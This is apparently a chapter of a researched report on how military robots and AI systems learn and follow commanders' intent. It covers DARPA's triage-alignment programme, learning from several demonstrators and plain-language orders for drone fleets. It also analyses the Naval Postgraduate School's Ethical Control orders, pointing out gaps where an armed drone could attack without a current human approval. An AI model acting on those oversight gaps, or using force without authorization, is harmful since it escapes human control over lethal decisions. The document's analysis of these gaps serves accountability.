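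Fahim and colleagues use software to learn the rule from examples of good and bad runs. It looks for the shortest formula that separates the two, allowing for some mislabelled examples. To allow for faulty sensors, it considers every version of a recording that differs from the original by up to a set number of errors, and requires at least one version to fit the formula. In tests on recordings with errors, it found formulas closer to the true ones than an existing method did.

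A soldier could use such software to write a rule by sorting drives into good and bad, without learning formal logic. But the shortest formula may reflect a coincidence. If every good crossing took place after dark and every bad one in daylight, "never cross in daylight" could separate them just as well as the rule about the far bank, with a shorter formula.

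## When teachers disagree: DARPA's battlefield triage programme

Software can learn a rule from good and bad river crossings only if someone can say which crossings were good. On many military decisions, experienced people disagree. In March 2022, DARPA announced In the Moment, a research programme on algorithms for such decisions. The algorithms choose which casualty to treat first. Anyone who lets several soldiers teach one robot will also face disagreement among the teachers, although DARPA's algorithms don't drive anything and soldiers don't teach them in the field.

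DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) contrasts these decisions with those of a self-driving car. Developers can decide in advance how much risk a car should take, because the rules of the road rarely change. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, thought this would not work for the military because "commander's intent changes from scenario to scenario".

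### Why triage

Triage means sorting casualties by priority, given the tactical situation, the mission and the supplies at hand. DARPA chose it for its 2022 call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)*, because medics have to decide quickly, with too little information and with conflicting values. DARPA wanted algorithms that could eventually work "human-off-the-loop", without a person approving each decision, and it excluded proposals that relied on a person to make the difficult decisions.

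The call describes two possible uses. In one, soldiers with little medical training would rely on an algorithm modelled on a small group of triage experts, whose judgement would become the standard for the whole force. In the other, an algorithm in a field hospital would follow the hospital's commander, a senior surgeon whom the army would probably hold responsible for the algorithm's decisions. The second use is closer to what commander's intent requires, because the algorithm would learn from the person who answers for the result, whereas the system in the covert-driving trials learned from whoever held the game controller.

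### Describing a medic in numbers

The programme describes a decision-maker by a few measurable attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues use four in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Merit focus is how much a medic favours patients who were not to blame for what happened, and affiliation focus is how much the medic favours patients from their own unit. The other two are concern for personal safety and willingness to leave current patients to search for more.

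Researchers measure these attributes with multiple-choice questions about invented emergencies. Each answer has a score, so a medic who keeps choosing soldiers from their own unit gets a high score for affiliation focus. But a medic who always makes moderate choices and one who swings between extremes could both average 50 out of 100. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns each person's answers into a probability distribution and compares it with the algorithm's distribution using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

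DARPA expected a reference group of only three to five trusted experts and did not require them to agree. Each expert would occupy a region on a map with the attributes as its axes. In the first phase, an algorithm had to fall within the largest cluster of experts, and in the second it had to match one person.

The idea came from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about the edge of a tumour, so researchers check whether a computer's outline falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. This works well when the experts' answers cluster around one value. But if half the experts score 10 and half score 90, an algorithm that scores 50 is within the range but resembles none of them. DARPA anticipated this and asked bidders how they would handle experts whose answers form more than one cluster.

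### Steering a language model

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested whether instructions could make a language model's decisions reflect a chosen attribute. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and sticking to protocol, and labelled the choices as high or low on the relevant attribute. A model without these instructions makes the same choices whether the target is high or low, so its scores for the two targets average 50 per cent.

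The researchers then told each model which attribute to express. Llama 2 13B, the best of the four models, rose to 80 per cent for high targets and 76 for low ones. The researchers next asked it five times to express the desired attribute and five times to express its opposite, and subtracted the second set of votes from the first. This raised its scores to 83 and 86 per cent. Asking five times for the desired attribute alone made no difference. Falcon 7B did not benefit from either method, and its average over high and low targets stayed just under 50 per cent.

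These scores measure how well a model follows an instruction about values, and the researchers had made the labels obvious to human readers. The scores don't show that the model would decide like any particular medic. All four models are also far weaker than those available in late 2026.

In *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025) have a language model score each option from 0 to 100 on an attribute. They then use simple arithmetic, rather than the model, to pick the option whose score is closest to the target. This raised the average alignment score by 31 per cent over having the model choose directly.

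In their example, an army medic has two patients, a soldier from the medic's own unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy with a severe thigh wound. The rules of engagement require the medic to treat American and non-American casualties neutrally. The unsteered model cites the rules and chooses to treat the enemy. The steered model has a target of 90 for "ingroup bias", which is much the same attribute as affiliation focus. It scores treating the soldier at 100 and treating the enemy at 0, so it chooses the soldier, whose score is closer to the target, and gives group affiliation as the reason.

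The steered algorithm did better by the researchers' measure. Treating the soldier first might be right on medical grounds, but the rules exclude affiliation as a reason. Once the target is set, nothing in the arithmetic blocks a choice that breaks the rules. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, and it forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality. Even if two medics honestly differ in affiliation focus, not every setting of it is lawful.

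Real decisions usually involve several attributes at once, which makes matching harder. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method with up to six attributes on general moral questions and up to five on chatbot replies. Their best results were 59 per cent on the moral questions and 68 per cent on the replies, where random choice would score roughly half. Because the model scores the options only once, a user can change the target and get new decisions immediately, which would suit a commander whose priorities change during an operation.

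### Do medics trust an algorithm that decides as they do?

The programme measured success by whether people would delegate decisions. Participants saw the choices of several unnamed decision-makers, rated how much they trusted each one and said whether they would delegate to it. DARPA wanted participants to prefer the matched algorithm to an unmatched one 60 per cent of the time in the first phase and 85 per cent in the second, although one passage of its call gives the second figure as 80.

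In an early trial, Cohn and colleagues tested 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics on their concern for the number of lives saved and their concern for patients' later quality of life. Closer alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The researchers had asked roughly 12 questions per attribute, although their analysis suggested that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50.

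In their next study, the researchers shortened the scenarios and showed a standard score for the severity of each injury. Alignment on lives saved now predicted trust, but alignment on quality of life did not. They then rescored the same answers with a method calibrated on a larger group, and alignment on each attribute predicted trust. Rescoring data after a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, so the same result in a new sample would be more convincing.

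McVay and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Each participant judged one algorithm matched to them, one unmatched and one deliberately mismatched. Alignment predicted trust only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.22, accounting for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in ratings. But when participants had to choose between the matched and the unmatched algorithm, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time. Both results can hold because some people rate every algorithm high and others rate every algorithm low, which matters less in a direct choice. Participants' answers to written questions also predicted whom they treated and evacuated first in virtual reality, so the attributes seem to describe part of how people behave.

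Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with the American tools in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, does not give results.

The American programme's second phase was to cover mass-casualty events, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a second phase on cybersecurity, where the algorithm has to balance keeping data secret, accurate and available. Kitware, which builds some of the algorithms, still gives 85 per cent delegation as the goal.

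### Is agreement a good reason to trust?

There is a good case for matching a trusted person. Shattuck wanted subordinates to decide as their commander would in the same situation, and matching an algorithm to a hospital's commander is an attempt to do the same. A surgeon delegating to a junior colleague looks for someone with similar priorities. She will answer for the decisions, and if the medical facts don't determine whom to treat first, her priorities should count for more than those of a programmer she has never met. A numerical target is also easier to question than an instinct. A legal adviser who saw "affiliation focus: 90" could object before the algorithm made any decisions about patients.

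People may trust whoever agrees with them, even when both are wrong. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) showed triage decisions to 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant. These participants had little basis for judging triage decisions, so their trust must have depended largely on agreement. Medics know more, but a surgeon who habitually underestimates internal bleeding would probably also trust an algorithm that does the same. The published trust experiments did not measure how many patients would have survived.

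Matching can also make a competent algorithm worse. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), the unsteered model treats a thief first because the thief has more serious injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. With a high target for "moral desert", the model treats the other patient, who has more "moral merit". A trusted medic might well do the same, and copying that medic would spread the preference to every unit that used the software.

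*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that the decision to delegate should depend on the accuracy of an agent's beliefs and the actions available to it, as well as on whether its values match. This suggests dividing triage decisions into three steps. The law and the rules of engagement should first remove the options that nobody may choose. Medical evidence should then determine who is likely to die without treatment, because that question has a right answer even if nobody knows it at the time. The trusted person's priorities should decide only what remains. Matching those priorities is a sound aim in this last step, but it is risky to use matching in place of the law, the rules of engagement or medical evidence.

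### Left, right or into the boulder

A robot with several teachers needs some way to combine what they teach. Suppose a robot one metre wide must pass a boulder two metres wide in the middle of a lane. The robot's centre must stay at least 1.5 metres from the boulder's centre. One driver passes two metres to the left and another two metres to the right.

A robot that copies both drivers might choose its position *y*, in metres right of centre, to minimise its total squared error:

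(y + 2)² + (y − 2)²

Following either driver gives an error of 16. Driving straight at the boulder gives an error of 8, the lowest possible, so the robot that best fits the lessons hits it. This problem differs from the ambiguity of a single teacher's drives because each teacher's lesson here is clear.

| Way of combining the drivers | Robot's position at the boulder | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
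| Average them equally | 0 m | Hits it |
| Trust the left driver three times as much | 1 m left | Hits it |
| Trust the left driver seven times as much | 1.5 m left | Just scrapes past |
| Keep a separate model of each driver and pick one | 2 m left or right | Clears it |
| Let the commander choose | The side the commander picks | Clears it |

Weighting teachers by skill therefore helps only if the weights are so lopsided that the robot nearly ignores one of them. Keeping a separate model for each teacher works better, as long as the robot sticks with one. If it chose a model again every half second, it could weave from side to side and still hit the boulder. Separate models also make it possible to trace a bad habit to one teacher and remove it, but each model has fewer examples to learn from.

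Averaging the drivers' goals is safer than averaging their actions. If the robot infers a reward function from each driver, both functions will penalise hitting the boulder, and so will their average. But averaging goals can still fail. Suppose one driver cares only about staying hidden and the other only about arriving before dawn. A robot that averages their reward functions may take a partly exposed route and arrive after sunrise, which would be useless to a commander who needed either concealment or an early arrival.

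The commander could avoid this by choosing between the models, if they had informative labels. A new commander would learn very little from "Corporal Reyes's driving". Attributes like those in the triage programme could help by describing one driver as willing to take long detours to stay hidden and another as willing to accept exposure to save time. The commander could then choose a priority without having met either driver. A later section discusses who may join the pool of teachers, which is a matter of authority.

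### Good and bad teachers

Some disagreement comes from lack of skill. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) notes that novices may leave out situations, give ambiguous examples or fail at the task they are demonstrating. They also have to guess what the robot has learned from the few attempts they watch, and they use that guess to choose the next lesson. In two experiments, with 30 and 36 people, feedback based on this account improved teaching efficiency by about 169 to 180 per cent over unguided teaching. A gain this large suggests that armies should train teachers before ranking them.

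Mixing skilled and unskilled teachers can cancel out the benefit of more data. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to fit a square nut over a peg. A simple network succeeded about 79 per cent of the time after copying 200 demonstrations by one skilled operator, but only about 53 per cent after copying 300 by six people of varying skill. A network with a memory of recent steps fell only from about 84 to 78 per cent. One likely reason is that remembering its own recent movements helps it stick to one person's way of doing the task, as the robot at the boulder needs to do.

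Engineers can rank those operators fairly because they can check whether a nut is on a peg. Ranking is much harder when good teachers disagree about the aim. If engineers score drivers by travel time, a robot that weights its teachers by score will learn to ignore the most careful one. In triage, a score for skill would partly reflect the values of whoever wrote the answer key.

### Two million hours of drone video

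Ukraine has pooled video from far more operators than any robotics laboratory could. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, had collected two million hours of battlefield drone video since 2022. OCHI combines feeds from more than 15,000 drone crews and was originally meant to let commanders watch nearby crews' video on one screen. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters that the footage could train AI in combat tactics, spotting targets and judging how well weapons work. Reuters also described Avengers, a defence ministry system that already used AI to find about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video.

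A system that recognises tanks in the crews' video learns mostly from the labels people attach to the pictures, so the crews' orders matter little. But a system that learns tactics from the same video would copy the crews' decisions about when to follow, wait and attack. It would be learning from thousands of crews, most of whom were only trying to do their jobs.

Public reporting does not establish which rules of engagement those crews were under. The rules may have varied between sectors and changed over nearly three years of war, for example when fighting reached a town that civilians had not left. Video alone would not show which rules applied, or whether a crew turned away from a house because it was ordered to, because it saw a child or because the battery was low. A system trained on the footage might also learn to assume that anyone moving near the front is probably a soldier. Even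 if that is a reasonable guess where most civilians have fled, it could be disastrous in a city where they have stayed.

Even two million hours of footage would not average out a rule that most of the pilots followed or a mistake that most of them made. An allied army that bought a model trained on the archive would have its own rules of engagement. It could find out where they differed from the rules the crews were under only if each crew's unit, date and orders had been stored with the video.

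## Corrections and orders in words: robots that ask back

A pilot could explain in one sentence why a drone turned away from a house, and a commander could state a purpose directly, without relying on a driver to demonstrate it. The robot still has to connect the words to things it can detect, and an order often leaves out something it needs. A soldier can ask for the missing information. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army research enables robots to learn new concepts* (2021) describes a project to let robots do the same when an order mentions an unfamiliar object. Felix Gervits of the laboratory led the experiments and the software design.

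### Twenty-two people playing a robot

In *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?*, Gervits, Roque and colleagues (2021) first wanted to learn what people ask. They recruited 22 participants through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each steered a virtual robot around a spacecraft and had to put six tools, mixed in with 12 others, into the right containers. The tools had invented names such as "temporal emitter", so participants couldn't tell from a name what a tool looked like. An experimenter played the commander by text chat and usually answered questions with as little information as possible.

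In 13 hours, the participants sent 1,122 messages, of which 760 were questions. Half of all messages contained an open question, such as "What color is it?", and 15 per cent contained a yes-or-no question. On average, participants put 77 per cent of the tools in the right place.

Among the ten participants who received orders from the commander, those who asked mostly about locations tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.72. The researchers suggest that these questions didn't help because the experimenter didn't know where the objects were. People who were already lost may also have asked more location questions. A platoon leader may likewise know no more than the robot about what is behind the next ridge.

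The same ten people took 42 per cent longer to carry out high-level orders, such as "The tesla capacitor goes in the secondary cabinet, shelf B", than orders broken into steps, though they did equally well with both. Part of the delay probably arose because only the step-by-step orders gave the tool's location. But a commander who states only the result will often leave out such details too.

### Choosing a question

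Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution*, then built software that chooses the question likely to remove the most uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the probability of one possible answer. Suppose a soldier asks for "the reserve can" and the robot sees eight fuel cans, two in each of four colours. One can is large and the other seven are small. Asking about colour is worth 2 bits, while asking about size is worth only 0.54, because the answer will probably be "small". Asking "Is it red?" is worth 0.81. The robot therefore asks about colour first, which leaves two cans, and then asks about something that differs between them.

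The software also works out the smallest set of properties that would tell all the objects apart, so it doesn't ask about the others. In a simulation of the spacecraft, it needed 1.75 questions per order, about the same as the human participants' 1.72. A simpler program that asked about unknown properties at random needed 2.75. In randomly generated worlds where objects differed in only three properties, the software needed 1.80 questions and the random program needed 5.09. The simulated partner always gave correct answers, so both programs always found the right object.

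The researchers also demonstrated the software on a virtual robot and planned tests on physical robots, where noise might drown out an answer. Gervits pointed out that a robot may not understand the reply to "What does the object look like?" It can interpret the reply to "What shape is it?" more easily, but that question is not always useful.

A robot can also ask when an order doesn't match what its camera shows. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (2024) reproduces an exchange in which a commander orders a robot down a hallway to a spot beneath an overhead light. The robot's side replies that no such light is visible from its current position, and the commander asks for a photo.

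These questions help the robot find the right object or place, but not understand what the order is for. Even the questions that the spacecraft researchers classed as "goal-related" were ones like "What's next?" A robot could find the right fuel can without knowing whether the platoon needs it for a generator tonight or for a truck that is about to leave.

### Turning a correction into features

FLEX, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and New York University, tries to work out the purpose behind a correction. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm carrying coffee over a table when its user objects, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The software then takes four steps:

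1. ADD: A language model receives a description of the scene, the original instruction, all corrections so far and the robot's list of features. If the features do not account for the new correction, the model proposes one that does, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code to calculate it.
2. GENERALIZE: The model describes the purpose of the correction in a sentence or two and broadens any feature that the purpose covers. Distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronic devices.
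3. MASK: The model considers each feature separately and drops those it judges irrelevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.
4. The robot learns new weights for the remaining features from demonstrations, using the same maximum-entropy approach as the covert drives.

FLEX therefore uses words to decide which features matter and demonstrations to decide how much. It still needs someone to demonstrate.

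The researchers tested FLEX on a small grid where a robot had to avoid hazards such as a hot stove. They compared it with a method that only adds features, one that only removes them from a long starting list, and a single request to the language model for a new list. A score of 1 means the best possible route and 0 the worst.

| What the correction called for | FLEX | Only adding | Only removing | Single request |
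| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding a feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Broadening a feature | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Removing a feature | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

In separate tests of each step, ADD made the wrong edit 8.6 per cent of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7 per cent and MASK 3.8 per cent. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would include at least one wrong edit, though not every wrong edit changes the route. The language model was GPT-4o, which is old by late 2026, and a current model might make fewer mistakes.

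Twelve people then typed five corrections in a row for each of three methods while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding their intent, but not for ease of use. The researchers had told them what preference to teach and shown them the ideal path, so the study tested whether people could put a known preference into words, which is easier than working out what they want while a robot is moving. The researchers also combined these corrections with demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX had learned the preference by the end of the sequence.

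One stage of the test shows how a robot can appear to have learned more than it has. A phone lies so close to the laptop that the arm avoids both, and the user types, "Good, don't spill on my laptop." But the robot has a feature only for the laptop, so when someone takes the laptop away, the robot no longer avoids the phone and the user has to correct it again.

Suppose a soldier types "Keep away from the mosque" to the robot that learned covert driving. FLEX could add the missing feature, as long as the map labels the building as a mosque. It might then broaden the feature to religious buildings, which may be what the commander wants, or to all buildings, in which case the robot would lose its cover. The model can use only properties listed in the scene description, so the result depends partly on whoever labelled the map.

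Removing features is riskier. The model uses the instruction and corrections to select relevant features, so it could drop the danger zones on the map because nobody had mentioned mines. An army would have to protect such features from editing. FLEX also doesn't use language to set weights, so saying "stay even further away" doesn't change how strongly the robot avoids something. The researchers warn that the language model's common sense fails for counterintuitive preferences, which are common in war. For example, an order to ford a river beside an intact bridge looks like a mistake unless you know the bridge may be mined.

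### Plain-language orders for drones and vehicles

The US military is trying to direct whole fleets with language. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent, given by speech, typing or touch, into instructions for many kinds of vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group helps run the contest, wants people to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language.

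The sample orders are narrower than that. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), one is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a formation. Another has the vehicles hold position and save their batteries until they get new orders, unless a threat crosses a line called Bravo. The second order covers a contingency but doesn't define a threat or specify how the vehicles should respond to one.

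DroneDJ (2026) describes five phases, from software alone to live demonstrations. On 19 November, Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relayed an official announcement that the programme had advanced and that results would be public when the contest ended. Until then, outsiders can't judge how well any entry turns intent into action.

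The military has released video of a related experiment, held on 8 January 2026, in which a leader drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator says the leader drone will "identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. Both accounts could be true if the leader drone only located targets that the operator had already chosen. Whether the drone or the operator chose the targets matters a great deal for the law. Designating three tanks is also much simpler than stating an intent.

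Companies describe more ambitious systems. Primordial says it has field-tested voice-operated drones for Army special operators, and has shown them to reporters. Terrill (2026), in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, reports that Rivet's chief executive plans for soldiers to command an AI agent, which would then command the robots and drones. Rivet has not demonstrated this in combat, and it would add another layer of interpretation between the commander and the vehicle.

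Some civilian robots have no separate stage for interpreting orders. Instead, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Google's RT-2, from 2023, is an early example. Such a model learns from recorded robot movements and from pictures and text on the web, so it may recognise a bridge or a mosque without anyone writing a feature for it. But it is harder to check, because it may produce no intermediate instruction for an officer to read. An orchestrator can show the officer "vehicle 3, watch the north road" before vehicle 3 moves.

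### Screening a bridge

Suppose a commander tells a ground robot with a camera, a radio and a smoke launcher to "screen the bridge so the convoy crosses unseen". Shattuck would probably have approved of the order because it gives a purpose and leaves the method open, but the robot still has many choices to make.

| What the robot must decide | Where an answer could come from | Likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
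| Which place to protect | The words | The bridge, if there is only one nearby |
| What counts as success | The words | The convoy is across and nobody has seen it |
| What "screen" means | Training data | In Army usage, watch for the enemy and give early warning; in everyday English, hide something from view |
| Where to wait | Training data | A tree line overlooking the road, or beside a wall if it learned from the covert drives |
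| Whether a distant shape is a truck or a tractor | Training data | Whichever it most resembles |
| Who must not see the convoy | Nowhere | Enemy patrols, or also drones and local farmers |
| Whether to reveal itself to draw a patrol away | Nowhere | None |
| Whether the convoy should stop or hurry if a patrol appears | Nowhere | None |
| How long to wait if the convoy is late | Nowhere | None |

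A sentence in an order may omit something the robot needs to know and hasn't learned, such as how long to wait. The answer may be in another part of the written order, in the rules of engagement or in the commander's head. Without it, the robot may stay until its battery runs out or leave when an engineer's default timer expires, and an observer could mistake either for a tactical decision.

A language model's answers from training data are often right, which can make the wrong ones hard to notice. The training data may be enough to predict what a typical commander would want, but it won't include the fact that this commander lost a convoy last month after waiting too long at a bridge and would now rather risk being seen than arrive late.

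Some missing answers matter more than others. If a shepherd with a phone walks towards the bridge, the word "unseen" in the order gives the robot a reason to stop the shepherd, but not permission to use force. Only the rules of engagement, within the law, can give that permission. A robot that treats the order's purpose as permission has misunderstood the order, even if the convoy crosses unseen.

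### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a patrol approaches the bridge. The robot can stay hidden and report the patrol, or drive off noisily to draw it away. The robot estimates an 80 per cent chance that the commander would want it to stay hidden. It loses 50 points for a wrong choice and 5 for asking, because a radio transmission might reveal its position.

| What the robot does | Expected cost |
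| --- | --- |
| Stays hidden without asking | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| Asks and is sure to get a reply | 5 |
| Asks with a 50 per cent chance of a reply | 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 |
| Asks, but the reply will come too late | 5 + 10 = 15 |

Asking helps if the commander knows the answer and can give it in time. If jamming blocks half the replies, asking is no better than guessing, and if the patrol will arrive before the reply, asking is worse. The spacecraft experiment is little help here, because Gervits and colleagues left the effects of time pressure to future research.

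The guidance for the Orchestrator contest requires the software to keep working when the connection comes and goes, and to show operators how much contact they really have, to prevent "false assumptions of control". An operator who expects the robot to call before it reveals itself may hold back an order that would have stopped it.

The robot can ask many of its questions before it leaves. The commander could say who might be watching, whether the robot may reveal itself and when it should give up, and software could store some of those answers as formal mission orders. Answering takes the commander's time, and Holder feared that this could make a robot more trouble than it is worth. If the corporal beside the robot answers because the commander is busy, the robot learns the corporal's idea of the mission, which may differ from the commander's.

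The hardest failure to prevent is when the robot doesn't know it needs to ask. If it is wrongly certain that "screen" means "hide", it sees only one possible answer, so the entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 and the formula for choosing questions gives no value to asking what the word means. The robot then drives to the bridge without asking and launches smoke that is visible to everyone in the valley.

The commander could catch that mistake by having the robot present its plan first, as the company commanders in Shattuck's study did with theirs. But a plan can look right for the wrong reason, just as the arm avoided the phone only because it was near the laptop. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), people correct a robot by moving an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, so that only that object can explain the correction. A commander could test a plan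 similarly by moving the suspected enemy post to the other bank on the map and asking for a new plan. If the robot still chooses the same hiding place, now in full view of the post, it probably chose that place the first time without considering what the enemy could see.

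## Orders that carry their own rules: the Naval Postgraduate School's Ethical Control

A commander can review a robot's plan only if people can read it. Don Brutzman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university in California, propose writing the order itself so that both officers and robots can use it. Their scheme, Ethical Control, turns a mission into a flow chart of goals. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report funded by the weapons maker Raytheon, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) argue that military units deal with moral problems by following orders that already comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and that robots can do the same without moral reasoning of their own.

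### Success, failure or exception

Each goal in an order can end in success, failure or an "exception", and the order states what the robot should do next in each case. An exception occurs when the robot meets unexpected trouble or is about to break a constraint. A constraint is a limit that applies while the robot pursues a goal, such as staying out of a safe zone.

Brutzman and Blais (2020), in slides also titled *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, give the example of an underwater robot that searches area A. If the search succeeds, the robot takes a sample there, and if it fails, the robot goes on to area B. Brutzman and Blais think a tactical officer should be able to read such an order and say, "my team can carry it out themselves". If the officer can't say that, the order probably needs rewriting anyway.

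Limiting each goal to three outcomes also makes testing easier. If an order has eight goals and no loops, the mission can go at most 3⁸, or 6,561, ways, and software can try them all. Loops remove that limit, but naval missions need them because ships patrol and track until something changes. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, allow loops as long as a time limit ends them.

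### Pirates and a merchant ship

*PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml* (Brutzman, 2019) is an order for an armed drone that defends a merchant ship from pirates in small boats. The February 2020 version has 49 goals, which the table groups into steps.

| Goals | What the drone does | After success | After failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11–12 | Launches and flies to the area | Looks for the ship | Returns for recovery |
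| 13 | Finds the ship, reports its position and marks it | Tracks the ship | Asks for guidance |
| 14 | Tracks the ship from beyond small-arms range and checks for new orders | Starts the warning phase | Keeps tracking |
| 31 | Contacts the commander to confirm its authority | Identifies the boats | Not stated |
| 32.0–32.2 | Photographs the boats, classifies them as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and reports | Asks for approval | Mostly not stated |
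| 32.3 | Gets a human commander's approval of the classifications | Prepares to warn the pirates | Returns to tracking |
| 33–34 | Alerts the merchant crew, then warns the pirates by loudspeaker, light, siren, smoke and radio | Watches the response | Mostly returns to tracking |
| 35.1 | Checks whether the pirates are retreating | Returns to tracking | Checks whether they are attacking |
| 35.2 | Checks whether the pirates are attacking | Attacks them | Keeps watching |
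| 36–37 | Checks for new orders and, if there are any, fires a warning shot | Confirms its authority again | Keeps watching |
| 40–41 | Attacks the boats, then checks whether they are retreating | Returns to tracking | Stays close and checks for new orders |

Most exceptions send the drone back for recovery.

Goal 32.3 is the only goal whose description requires a person's approval before the drone continues. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) treats this approval as the authorization for lethal force too. The order then lets the drone, without further approval, warn the pirates, watch them and attack if it concludes that they are attacking. Some of the steps between the approval and the attack have durations of 6,000 seconds (100 minutes), and the drone can repeat them, so the approval could be hours old when the drone attacks. In their 2020 report, Brutzman and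 colleagues want the commander to order lethal force before the drone uses it, but the file has no step for receiving that order between goal 35.2 and the attack.

A close reading of the file turns up other gaps:

- Goal 31 has no failure branch. By the default rule in the diagrams, failure then leads to the same next step as success, so a drone that cannot confirm its authority carries on as if it had.
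- The approval in goal 32.3 appears only in a description written for people. The command for the drone is a general one for monitoring transmissions. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that this command needs to distinguish sending from receiving, so a drone might count a request for approval as the approval itself.
- The warning shot and the attack use the same command, titled "Attack pirate boats". Only the descriptions differ.
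- No branch leads to goal 43, where people monitoring the attack could interrupt it, or to goal 22, which covers low fuel.

This is a research example, and the file still contains notes marked "TODO". Anyone who follows the branches can find the gaps, which is a reason to write orders this way. Nobody could find a missing permission by reading the ten weights the covert-driving robot learned.

### What the ontology checks

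The researchers convert each order into a form that software can check against an ontology, a formal vocabulary with logical rules. Its terms include mission, goal, constraint and vehicle. Under its rules, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and each goal can have at most one next goal for each outcome. A vehicle qualifies for a mission only if it can carry out every goal and recognise when it is about to break any constraint.

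In the 2022 paper, Brutzman and colleagues write that the ontology can also be used to prove that no possible run of a mission breaks a constraint. But they assume that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to notice when it is about to break one. If the camera misses a family behind a wall, the family is in danger even if the mission has a constraint that protects civilians and the proof is valid. The conditions for success and failure are also outside the model, and are described in text and diagrams for developers and commanders.

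The ontology's language also causes problems because it treats missing information as unknown, not false. Suppose a rule requires every attack to have an approval, and an order includes an attack without one. The software may infer that an unstated approval exists, when an inspector would want a warning that it is missing. The researchers were exploring a different language, SHACL, to avoid such problems.

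The published checks are more modest than the proofs. The Naval Postgraduate School's project web page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, gives three queries for each mission, which list the goals and branches, find the first goal, and look for goals that can lead back to themselves. The page leaves checking that the necessary ethical constraints are present to future queries. None of the current queries looks specifically for goals the robot can never reach, such as goal 43.

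### Tests at sea and in simulation

The school's underwater robots used earlier versions of this approach at sea. Phoenix, a six-foot vehicle from the 1990s, worked out its missions by reasoning logically from rules. The missions succeeded, but the researchers concluded that they could not, in general, prove such a mission correct in advance. Its larger successor, Aries, followed a fixed set of goals, and the researchers checked every possible outcome. Neither robot had ethical constraints in its mission software.

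By 2020, the team had demonstrated an eight-phase rescue of a sailor overboard in an interactive program that simulated a team of people and robots. The team also displayed its example missions in AUV Workbench, its own simulator of vehicle motion. In December 2020, Jon Cefalu demonstrated a program that exhaustively tests variations of a mission and detects loops. He also connected the pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text game built on the language model GPT-3, which produced some outlandish replies. No published trial appears to have tested an order with ethical constraints on a real vehicle.

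One example mission shows the purpose of a checkpoint. An enemy plants transmitters on a hospital ship so that its signals resemble a threat. In one version of the order, a robot swarm attacks whenever the signal is strong enough, and it damages or sinks the ship. In the other, the swarm must identify the ship and ask a person to confirm the attack. The person refuses, and the robots search for the intruders instead. The researchers wrote both the deception and the responses, so the example doesn't show how often a real swarm would identify the ship correctly, or how often an officer with seconds to decide would refuse.

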